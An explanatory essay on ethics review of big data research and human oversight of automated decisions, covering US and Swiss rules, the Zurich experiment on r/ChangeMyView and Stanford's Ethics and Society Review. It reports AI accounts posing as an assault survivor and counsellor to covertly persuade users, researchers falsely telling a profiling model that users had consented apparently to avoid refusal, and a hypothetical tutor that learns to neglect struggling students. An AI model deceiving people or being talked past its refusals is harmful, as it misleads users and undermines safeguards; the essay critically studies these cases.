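# Ethics review of big data research and human oversight of automated decisions in companies

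## Ethics committees, automated decisions and human checkpoints

Ethics review of research and human oversight of automated decisions are both meant to prevent harm from data-driven systems by having a person with the power to say no examine what a study or a piece of software does to other people. An ethics committee judges a whole project, usually once and before it starts. It can approve a study of a million people in one meeting and never see what happens to any of them. A human checkpoint is a step in a company's process where someone judges a single decision, such as a rejected job application or a suspended account, while the system runs. That person reviews one case after another, often without being able to see whether the system as a whole makes sense.

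### From the Belmont Report to the Common Rule

Ethics committees appeared in the 1950s and 1960s, originally to protect participants from harms like physical pain and psychological distress, according to Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2021) in *Ethics review of big data research*. Such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and usually a research ethics committee elsewhere.

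The principles behind the American system come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in April 1979. The website PolicyRisk lists them as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means people decide for themselves whether to take part, which is why researchers ask for informed consent. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing it against the good a study may do. Justice concerns who carries the risk, so researchers should not pick prisoners or poor people just because they are easy to recruit.

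A board needs something more definite than principles, and in the United States it has the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published it in 1991, and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same text. According to the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, regulators kept the 1981 definition of "human subject" unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) recounts that the rule then stayed almost the same until 2017. By then, many health researchers were analysing stored records and tissue samples without meeting anybody, and the agencies rewrote the rule with this in mind. The wording in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) still applied in late 2026.

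### How a project moves through review

The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. A project with federal money is therefore covered only if it counts as research. HHS defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", so purpose matters more than method. A hospital that surveys its patients to shorten its own waiting times is probably not doing research, but it is if it designs the same survey for a journal article. The definition also excludes journalism, oral history, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and national security operations.

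The research must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person whom the investigator either gets information from by interaction or intervention (a blood draw, an interview, a change to their surroundings) or about whom the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information". Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was watching or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. If there is no interaction or intervention, and the information is either not private or not identifiable, there is no human subject and the board has nothing to review.

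A project with human subjects may still be exempt. The federal rules of 1974 had no exemptions, but there are now eight. They include ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, brief harmless experiments with consenting adults, taste tests, and several kinds of secondary research (research on information collected for another purpose). A few exemptions require a "limited" review, in which the board checks mainly that the researchers protect people's privacy or that people gave broad consent, a one-time permission for future studies of a general type.

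The remaining studies get expedited or full review. Expedited review is for minor changes to approved studies and for listed types of study with minimal risk, meaning no more than the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. The chair or an experienced member can approve a study alone this way, but a study can be rejected only after full review. Full review requires a meeting with a majority of the board's members present. The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that there are proper arrangements for consent and, where relevant, privacy. It can waive consent for minimal-risk research that would otherwise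 be impracticable, if the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.

After a full review, an ethics board normally reviews a study again at least once a year. These reviews stop when only data analysis is left, unless the board decides otherwise. This makes sense for a drug trial, because the patients' participation has ended by then. But in a big data project the analysis is the whole study, and most of what could go wrong happens during it.

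HHS plans to loosen oversight of human-subjects research further. *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew-language article from October, describes an item on the department's regulatory agenda that would widen the exemptions for some low-risk research and make trivial changes to study plans easier. The department's reason is that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research," as quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile commentary. According to Blizovsky, HHS concedes that some studies would get less oversight. The department has not published the text of the new exemptions, so it is too early to know which studies would become exempt.

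### Why big data projects fall outside

Suppose a university team copies the posts of 200,000 users from a forum that anyone can read without an account. The team trains a model to predict from a person's writing whether that person is depressed, and it plans to publish the model. This is research, but the team contacts no one and changes nothing on the forum, so there is no interaction or intervention. The study would then involve human subjects only if the posts were identifiable private information. People who post on an open forum can hardly expect that nobody is reading, so on this view the posts are not private and the study has no human subjects.

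A cautious board might disagree, perhaps because some of the posts come from a support group whose members thought they were talking only to each other. That wouldn't change much, because the exemption for secondary research covers identifiable private information that is publicly available, as well as information that researchers record without identifiers if they promise not to contact or re-identify anyone. The team can qualify by deleting the usernames and making that promise.

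The best case for review is that, since the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, human subjects have included people about whom an investigator *generates* identifiable private information. A predicted diagnosis next to a username looks a lot like that, and it is hard to call the diagnosis publicly available when no user posted it. The argument is much weaker once the usernames are removed.

The Congressional Research Service points out that, under the rule, a genome sequence without a name or address attached does not count as readily identifiable. Ferretti and colleagues are stricter about coded data, where a key still links records to people. They write that studies using such data must go to review because someone could reveal or hack the key. The regulation's narrower test is whether the investigator can readily identify the person. Combining sources makes identification easier. Data &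 Society's 2015 report *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* gives the example of linking one person's several social media feeds, which together could expose their political views or immigration status even though each feed is public. Partly for this reason, the agencies are supposed to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

None of these definitions would have applied if a company had funded and conducted the forum study itself. The Common Rule generally does not cover privately funded research, although separate Food and Drug Administration rules can apply to studies of drugs and medical devices. Private involvement is one reason Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions did not need review under US law.

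Many universities send all their studies to a board, whoever funds them. Until recently they could commit to this by ticking a box on a federal form, the Federalwide Assurance, which let the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, enforce the rule in their privately funded studies too. OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) announced a plan to remove the box. HHS updated the form in March 2026, and the training provider CITI Program lists the removal among the key changes. Universities may keep the policy, but OHRP explained when it proposed the change that it will no longer oversee research they cover voluntarily.

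Suppose the forum study does get a full review. The board considers possible harms to the forum's users, such as a leak of the predictions, but not harms to job applicants if an employer downloads the published model two years later and runs it on them. Under the Common Rule, a board should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for. There is a decent reason for this, since a board that could weigh effects on public policy, the regulation's own example, could also block a study because its members disliked the likely conclusions. But most of the danger of a predictive model comes from its application. Ferretti and colleagues mention software that may be able to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Such software could also harm people who are not in the training photographs, and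 they probably have more to fear from it than those who are.

SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, has tried to soften this. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, it recommends that boards also try to minimise research-related risks to living people who are not human subjects. The recommendation is advisory, and it fits people whom the study itself puts at risk better than it fits the job applicants, who encounter the model long after the study has ended.

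Even a board with a wider remit would struggle to judge such a project in advance. Big data research often starts without a definite hypothesis, so the researchers themselves may not know which correlations they will find or who will reuse the data. Ferretti and colleagues add that many committees lack the technical knowledge to ask the right questions. One of their proposals, which has no equivalent in the American rule, is a second review after a study ends, at which the committee would decide whether the results should be released.

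### Three positions for a human

Ethics review ends long before the employer in this example rejects an applicant. The applicant's remaining protection is whoever at the company looks at the model's output.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines through a score, rank or recommendation. The second half of the definition matters, because companies often describe a score as mere advice. (The European Union's highest court has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.)

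A human can oversee an automated decision from three positions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a good way to tell them apart, which is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. If a person has to approve each case, no decision is made until they do. Engineers call this a "human in the loop", and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. If a person monitors the system and can step in, the decision goes through by default. This is a "human on the loop", and it works more like a switch. In the third position, a person sets the rules beforehand, such as the score below which the software rejects an applicant, and reviews logs or totals afterwards. Baum and Laux treat setting rules and periodic review as separate modes, but in both, the person cannot change a decision while the system is making it.

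The difference between approving and monitoring is easy to underestimate. On a well-known scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level 5 acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the reviewer is off sick for a week, all the cases go through at level 6, whereas at level 5 they wait for approval.

One machine can have people in all three positions. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. People can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance.

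Whether a decision has taken effect matters more than how much time has passed. A supervisor who checks a day's rejections before the company sends them can still reverse a wrong one. A supervisor who checks them a week after they were sent can correct the threshold for later applicants, but those already rejected don't benefit unless someone reopens their cases. However, someone who reviews the totals may notice that the software rejects nearly everyone over 50, which is hard to see from a single file.

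None of these positions guarantees that the human does any good. To review a decision meaningfully, the person needs the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result. Baum and Laux similarly define oversight as requiring someone "systematically prepared" to monitor and intervene. They argue that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than a person who must click "approve" on every case. That seems right, though monitoring has problems too. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which describes how automation can make the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it.

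Human review of automated decisions often fails in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it. For example, a hiring program may mark an applicant as lacking a required certificate that is listed on the second page of the CV. The recruiter reads the CV with the program's result in mind and rejects the applicant anyway. Rubber-stamping is approving an output without examining the case, as when a manager at an online marketplace selects all 300 accounts that software has flagged for fraud and suspends them without opening one.

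The manager and the recruiter may need different fixes. The manager needs fewer cases or more time, and a reason to use that time. The recruiter had the time and did look, so more time might not help. It might help to hide the program's result until the recruiter has made their own decision.

These failures are hard to tell apart using a company's records. Both tend to produce a low override rate, meaning that reviewers change few of the automated outputs. An accurate system with careful reviewers also tends to have a low rate, because there is little to correct. To tell which situation it is in, a company needs some cases where it has independently determined the right decision.

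## University ethics committees in Switzerland and the Reddit experiment

Switzerland has two kinds of ethics committee, cantonal and university, and only the cantonal ones can legally forbid a study. Under the federal Human Research Act, researchers need permission from one of the seven cantonal committees before they start any study the Act covers. (A canton is roughly a Swiss state.) Universities run their own committees for research outside the Act. In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich asked one of these university committees to review a plan to have chatbots argue with strangers on Reddit.

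### Which studies need permission

The American rules depend mainly on whether researchers deal with people or use identifiable private information about them, while Swiss law starts from the research topic. The Human Research Act covers research on human diseases and on the structure and functioning of the human body, and the University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) gives examples of what the Act covers. Researchers need permission to scan people's brains while they decide what to buy, because this studies how the body functions, but not to track people's eyes to see how alert they are during the same decision. The Act covers a questionnaire about stress and heart attacks, but it doesn't normally cover a behavioural experiment with a hidden camera, because studies of mental processes in healthy people generally fall outside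 it.

Health research can also fall outside the Act if the data are anonymous. The team that predicts depression from forum posts, for example, would need permission unless it anonymised the posts, because depression is a disease. Under the Zurich policy, data are anonymous only if connecting them with a person is impossible or exceptionally difficult. Deleting the usernames probably wouldn't be enough, because anyone can find a post on an open forum by searching for a sentence from it. A team that isn't sure whether the Act applies can ask the cantonal committee. If the committee decides that it doesn't, it confirms this in a letter and has no further involvement.

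Much behavioural research on big data therefore needs no permission. *First do no harm*, an article on how researchers in psychology and sociology conduct such research, describes it as among the most underregulated research in Switzerland.

The university's own review is meant for these cases. Zurich's policy lists features that can make a study harmful even though the Act doesn't cover it, including deliberate deception, emotional stress, and subjects who don't know they are in an experiment. Each faculty must provide a committee, normally with at least five members from different fields and at least one from outside the faculty. A review may take no longer than two months. The committee can reject a project, but the researcher can then redesign and resubmit it.

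But the policy does not require researchers to submit such a study. It relies on researchers wanting a review, either because a funder or publisher insists on one or because they would like a second opinion. That is probably enough for most academics, who need grants and publications, but it has little influence on anyone willing to do without them.

### What committee members say they lack

Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenges of Big Data for Research Ethics Committees*, interviewed members of the seven cantonal committees, the ones with legal power. The members had little experience of reviewing big data research, lacked expertise in data science and were unsure how to reduce the risks of such projects. These problems reinforce each other. Committees learn to review big data projects through practice, but many projects never reach them because the data are anonymous.

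As remedies, Ferretti and colleagues suggest training in data science and the ethics of big data, outside experts or temporary boards for difficult projects, and precise practices that all the committees share. Interviews like these can't measure how often a committee made a bad decision. They also concern health research, so they are only indirect evidence about university committees that review social science.

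Researchers describe problems similar to those that committee members report. In *Working Through Ethics Review of Big Data Research Projects*, Favaretto, De Clercq and colleagues interviewed 35 Swiss and American researchers who used big data in psychology and sociology. The researchers complained of little support from committees, missing expertise and a lack of common criteria. They may resent committees for delaying their work, but committee members have no obvious reason to exaggerate how little they know.

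In February 2019, Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues searched for guidance on health-related big data and found 49 documents from governments, professional associations, charities and companies (*Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, 2020). Only 16 addressed ethics committees directly. All 49 mentioned privacy, and 44% discussed informed consent. Most of the recommendations named a principle to promote without specifying who should promote it or how, so a committee member who read all 49 documents might still not know whether to approve the forum study.

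In their paper on reforming ethics review, Ferretti and colleagues separate the persistent weaknesses of committees, which big data can make worse, from new ones that it creates. One persistent weakness is that two committees may judge the same project differently, which is a bigger problem when an international team needs approval in several countries at once. Some scholars argue that a project has a better chance of approval if someone from the researcher's own field sits on the committee. Committees also rarely disclose how they reach their decisions. Many members are unpaid volunteers, and their workload is growing because committees that once handled medicine and natural science now review social science too.

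The novel weaknesses fall into two groups. Purview weaknesses mean that a project never reaches the committee, for instance because a company or a group of amateur scientists runs it. Functional weaknesses, such as the lack of technical knowledge, leave a committee unable to judge the projects it does receive. It can then be too lenient or too strict, and may demand pointless changes to a harmless study or reject it. The committee can call in an expert, but the expert may well publish in the same field and so help to write the rules for their own work.

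Ferretti and colleagues admit that the division is not strict, but it is useful because the remedies differ. Training committee members doesn't help with a project that never reaches the committee. Widening the committee's remit may even do harm if it sends more projects to people who can't assess them.

The Reddit study did reach an ethics committee, which saw much of what was wrong with it, so neither problem fully applied.

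### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum run by volunteer moderators, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies there between November 2024 and March 2025, to measure whether the replies changed people's minds. The Decoder gives the total as 1,783 comments. They covered subjects such as dangerous dogs, housing costs and the Middle East, and the people who answered them did not know they were arguing with software.

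Some of the accounts used invented identities. The first news report, 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, mentions a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Such identities can make an argument more persuasive. A reader who would dismiss a general argument about sexual violence may be persuaded by someone who says that it happened to them.

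The team also tailored its arguments to each reader, using a separate AI model to guess the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation from clues in their posting history, such as regional slang or a mention of a first job. 404 Media's follow-up report, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, reproduces the instructions to this model. In them, the researchers falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. The most likely reason for this claim is that the model might otherwise have refused the task, which would mean the researchers knew what the ethical objection was.

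The researchers did have one safeguard. In a statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said that they had manually reviewed each comment to make sure it was not harmful. Because they did this before posting, there was a human in the loop in the strict sense. Yet the comments from the supposed assault survivor passed. The reviewers seem to have been checking for the wrong thing, though nothing suggests that they were rubber-stamping. A polite, sympathetic comment from a made-up trauma counsellor looks harmless to anyone who isn't asking whether it is true. The reviewers also wanted the experiment to succeed, so they were poorly placed to judge it.

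The AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters at changing people's views, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview with the bioethicist Samia Hurst, who also co-authored the study of the cantonal committees. But Dominique Sprumont, the president of the cantonal ethics committee in Vaud, called the Reddit experiment's scientific quality "more than dubious" in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

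### What the committee advised and what followed

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received the plan for the Reddit study as part of a larger project of four studies. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the project examined AI's potential "to reduce polarization in value-based political discourse". Only the Reddit study used chatbots.

The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and, as the university later told 404 Media, advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that such assessments are recommendations without legal force and that the researchers themselves are responsible for what they do. Because the study was about persuasion rather than disease or the body, the law did not require it to go to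 a committee that could forbid it, and it never did.

The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025). They told participants nothing during the experiment and admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. The request for a better justification was the easiest to satisfy, because researchers can improve their argument for a study without changing the study itself.

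The university says it had no authority over the experiment by the time it began. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher started the study only after leaving in September 2024, and that none of the university's researchers or students were involved while the study ran. However, a university official confirmed to Retraction Watch that the principal investigator received a formal warning. This is hard to reconcile with the university's account, because a warning normally implies that the university still has some authority over the person.

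The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after it had ended. They complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. In its reply, the ethics committee reported the warning but declined to block the paper, saying it had no power to do so. It also wrote that the project "yields important insights" and that risks such as trauma were minimal. On 26 April 2025 the moderators told the forum what had happened and published the exchange.

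The university's position changed within days of the outcry. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The university announced a detailed investigation, including of its own review procedures, and the ethics committee said it intended to adopt a stricter process and to coordinate with online communities before such experiments. The researchers first defended the study, but later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and decided not to publish their results.

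The canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was worried about the profiling of users, but told Swissinfo that she had not opened a formal investigation. She first had to find out whether to investigate the university or the individuals. The same uncertainty had let the university disclaim the study. It also made it harder to enforce data protection law, which is binding, unlike the committee's advice.

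### Consent, deception and minimal risk

The researchers argued that they had chosen an unusually fair setting, because people come to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their own views. They said that telling users which comments came from an AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking a rule. They also argued that their findings could help platforms defend themselves against people who manipulate users with AI and don't disclose it.

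This argument has some merit, since people who post on the forum invite strangers to change their minds. But the forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments, and people who agree to debate under those rules have not agreed to debate an AI presented as a rape survivor. A ChangeMyView moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

The claim that no honest version of the experiment was possible is too strong. Hurst accepts that researchers can sometimes do without consent, but only if the risk is low, no other method could answer the question and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. They must then tell the participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not tell them earlier, and let them withdraw their data. Other researchers who study misinformation ask people to join a study of "news consumption" and reveal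 the precise purpose at the end. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

Studying downloaded discussions or recruiting volunteers would not have given quite the same answer. People in a downloaded discussion can't respond to new arguments, and volunteers who know that they are in a study may read more suspiciously than ordinary Reddit users. The covert design added some realism. The main disagreement is over whether that realism justified deceiving people, and the researchers would have had to show that the weaker methods could not answer the research question. The committee more or less asked for this when it requested a better justification.

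Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the study was low risk and called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Hurst uses the usual standard, which compares a study's risks with those of daily life. She thinks the fake trauma therapist probably made the study more than low risk, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. I am less sure this is true on Reddit, where strangers often share them.

 

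The added risk to any one reader may well have been small, and the university's first reply was not absurd on that point. The better objection is about harm to the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A reader of Retraction Watch's article answered that such trust was misplaced to begin with. Perhaps it was, but a forum where people suspect every personal story of being fake is worse at changing minds, even when the stories are true. A committee that adds up the risks to each participant will miss this harm to the community.

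### Would a veto or the moderators have stopped it?

If the committee had been able to make its advice binding, the requirement to follow the platform's rules alone would have ruled out the study as the team ran it, because the forum banned AI-generated comments. The researchers would have needed an exception from the moderators or a different design. The requirement to inform participants "as much as possible" would have constrained them less, because they could have argued that informing participants beforehand was impossible.

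This assumes that the researchers remained under the committee's jurisdiction. A university can discipline its staff, but a researcher who leaves in September and starts the experiment in November can ignore a university veto about as easily as a recommendation. The Human Research Act applies to research that takes place in Switzerland, whoever the researcher works for, so a veto under a similar law would still have been binding after the change of job.

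Extending the Act to all research on behaviour would send thousands of harmless questionnaires to the cantonal committees, whose members already doubt their ability to review big data projects. A narrower law could require permission only when researchers deceive people or experiment on them without their knowledge. Zurich's policy already lists both as warning signs, so universities could apply such a law without a new theory of harm.

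Even a committee with legal power can only judge what it foresees. Hurst told Horizons that she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing at which participants could withdraw their data, but that she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as an abuse victim or a trauma therapist. That someone who knows the subject well might have missed this suggests that advance approval should include limits on what the software may claim about itself. The team could then have enforced a clear rule in its manual check, such as rejecting every comment with an invented biography.

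Consulting the moderators would probably have stopped this version of the study sooner. Hurst compares them to school administrators, whose permission researchers seek before approaching pupils. The moderators knew their own rules and what AI-generated comments would do to the forum, and they needed no training in data science to see the problem. They pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in and said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. But they also said they could not accept the active manipulation of members, so they would almost certainly have refused a covert experiment. A study with volunteers, or one that used old discussions, might have gone ahead.

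Ferretti and colleagues recommended in 2021 that committees involve research subjects and their communities in decisions, four years before the Zurich committee promised to do so. But a forum's moderators are volunteers whom its users may never have chosen, and they could refuse a study because it might embarrass them. A researcher studying whether moderators treat people fairly can hardly let them decide whether the study happens. Still, their permission seems a reasonable minimum for an experiment that plants false comments in their forum.

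A determined team could still have gone ahead without the moderators' permission. The accounts were active for about four months, and Reddit says it did not know about the experiment until afterwards. But if the researchers had asked first, the moderators would at least have known what to look for.

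## Stanford's ethics review as a condition of funding

The Zurich committee could only advise, and the researcher went ahead without following its advice. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) at Stanford University is also advisory, but its panel gives advice before researchers receive their funding. Since 2020, applicants for grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to explain how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. HAI releases a grant only after a panel of professors has finished reviewing the explanation.

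### Why the review is tied to grants

American ethics committees are not allowed to weigh the long-range effects of research, and much AI research never reaches them anyway. Stanford's IRB does not count a study as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour, according to *ESR*, the founders' own account (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021). Even researchers who go to the IRB may think only about the people in their laboratory. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus, one of the founders, describes a team developing wearable robots. It had considered every relevant risk to its participants, but not how the devices might affect people's privacy in ordinary use.

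The founders could have chosen gentler methods, such as checklists and drop-in advice, which are easy to provide but mostly reach researchers who already care about ethics. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, began requiring a statement on social impact with each paper in 2020, but by then researchers have already collected their data and built their models. Researchers apply for grants much earlier, and most have to apply eventually.

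Other funders also make funding conditional on ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to the European Union's research programme filled in an ethics checklist, after which outside experts screened many of the proposals that had scored well enough for funding. Stanford's review is unusual mainly because it considers how research affects everyone except the participants, whom it leaves to the IRB.

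### From the statement to the money

Applicants submit a statement of about a page with their grant proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to the society their research is aimed at, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second, they propose principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies the principles. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

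A later version of the instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, gives the example of software that senses things about people. The risk is that employers or authoritarian governments will use it for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the design decision is to run the software on the user's device and keep all the data there.

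HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. This saves the panel a lot of reading, but it also means that HAI already favors a project before anyone considers whether it is dangerous.

The panel's members come from departments such as computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and sociology. At least two of them read each proposal, one from roughly the applicants' field and one from a different one. Each writes comments and gives a score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The applicants never see the scores, which the chairs use to choose the most worrying projects for the whole panel to discuss. The panel then clears some projects immediately, with comments that the researchers are free to ignore, and asks the rest for a response.

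Those researchers reply in writing, the panellists read the reply and the chairs write back. If they make no progress by email, they meet. The first comments are anonymous, and after that the researchers deal with the chairs, so nobody has to argue openly with a colleague. The exchange usually takes one to two weeks, according to the scheme's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The replies, including any promises about the design, become part of the statement.

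Once the panel is satisfied, it recommends the project and HAI releases the money. The panel can also recommend against funding, but HAI insisted on keeping the final decision. If the researchers and the panel cannot agree, the case goes to HAI's executive leadership. Bloomfield argues in a law article on the US National Institutes of Health that science funders are especially inclined to encourage self-regulation, and HAI's arrangement fits that description.

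The panel can therefore delay a grant but cannot refuse one. It can also embarrass applicants, which may matter more than the delay. One engineer told interviewers that their team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because it did not want the panel to find an obvious one first.

### A tutor that gives up on struggling students

One of the first year's large grants went to six professors of computer science, education and psychology, who wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel worried about what the software would learn if its reward depended on keeping students engaged over the long term.

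Suppose the tutor can refer ten students a week to a human teacher for extra help. The help raises a well-prepared but bored student's chance of finishing the course from 60% to 90%, and a struggling student's chance from 10% to 20%. On average, referring ten bored students means three more finish, while referring ten struggling students means one more does. Software that is rewarded for the number of students who finish will learn to refer the bored ones. It would neglect struggling students without anyone having told it to, and its overall results would still look excellent. Students from poorer families would lose most, because they drop out more often.

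The researchers replied that solving this problem was one of the aims of their project, and promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout. Their answers to the panel's other two questions were more definite. When asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, they committed to a design that assumes a teacher is in the room. The panel also asked whose data the system would learn from, and they put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of this part and promised to test the system on diverse groups. An outsider could later check whether they had kept these commitments, but "consulting experts" can mean almost anything. A promise to publish the retention figures for low-income students separately would have been easy to check, and keeping it would have exposed the problem in the example. The panel accepted the answers and approved the project.

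The panel was even more lenient with a smaller project on sensing stress at work. It asked which design features would stop employers from using the technology to monitor their staff. The researchers instead described how they would protect the data in their own study. They eventually promised to explain the importance of privacy in every paper they published about the technology, and the panel recommended the grant. That promise might influence other researchers, but it seems unlikely to stop an employer who wants to know which workers are stressed.

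### Results from the first year

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29%), three of which went through more than one round. It eventually recommended all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues in the paperwork for the 35 seed grants. The panel's column includes only issues the researchers had not raised.

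| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others ("dual use") | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

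The panel found new risks in 26 of the 35 proposals, including 18 of the 25 that it cleared without asking for a response. This is probably the best evidence in the evaluation, because it comes from documents rather than people's memories, but it doesn't show that the risks were serious or that anyone reduced them. The panellists found many more problems than solutions, suggesting a way to reduce a risk only six times and a possible collaborator twice. Some researchers complained about this. A medical researcher said that the hard part was working out how important each concern was, and that the panel had not helped with it.

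The founders also surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed grants, and people from 23 projects answered. Of these respondents, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and Society Review*, the journal version of the paper, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). These figures fit 15 people out of 26, so a few projects probably sent more than one answer.

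The interval is wide because the survey was small. It accounts for chance in who responded, but not for the possibility that people who liked the review were more likely to respond. If each of the twelve projects that did not respond had sent one answer saying the review changed nothing, the share would have been about 40%.

Every respondent was willing to submit to the review again (interval 87% to 100%). This is less impressive than it sounds, because 37% of those whose projects the panel had cleared immediately would do so only if required, and the review is required for another HAI grant. The respondents who had gone through extra rounds all said they would submit again voluntarily, which is more telling because they had put in the most work, but only ten seed projects went through extra rounds.

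Researchers who belonged to neither the panel nor HAI's faculty then interviewed 16 of the grant holders, from 15 projects. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of these described significant changes. Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected one. Five did not think the review had changed their design, and the last said the comments concerned data the team had already collected. Four out of 16 is well below 58%, and is probably the better guide to how often the review had visibly changed a project by then.

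The engineer Sarah Billington describes one such change in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021). Her team was planning buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adjust in response. She says the panel worried that future employers might use the sensors to watch their staff, a risk the team had not thoroughly considered. The team began looking at new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and expanded its research to ask occupants how they did and did not want their data used.

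Answers like these can show that researchers found the process bearable and believed it helped them, but not what they would have done without it. Billington's team, for instance, was already discussing privacy and might have reached the same design by itself. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure people's attitudes before the review, and that a few applicants had chosen HAI's programme because of it. HAI could have learned more by giving the panel's comments to a random half of the projects it funded and, a year later, asking readers who did not know which projects had received comments to compare the research plans.

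Even that experiment would measure plans, not harm. Members of the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group, objected that the founders had evaluated how participants felt rather than whether the review achieved its purpose (Day, 2021, in *ESR*). The criticism is fair but difficult to act on, because if an employer misuses a stress sensor in ten years, it will be hard to tell whether a different paragraph in a grant application would have prevented it.

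### The review after five years

In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder, the organisers reported that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million in funding (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. The organisers do not say how many projects changed or how many the panel opposed, so the first-year study remains the main evidence on whether the review works.

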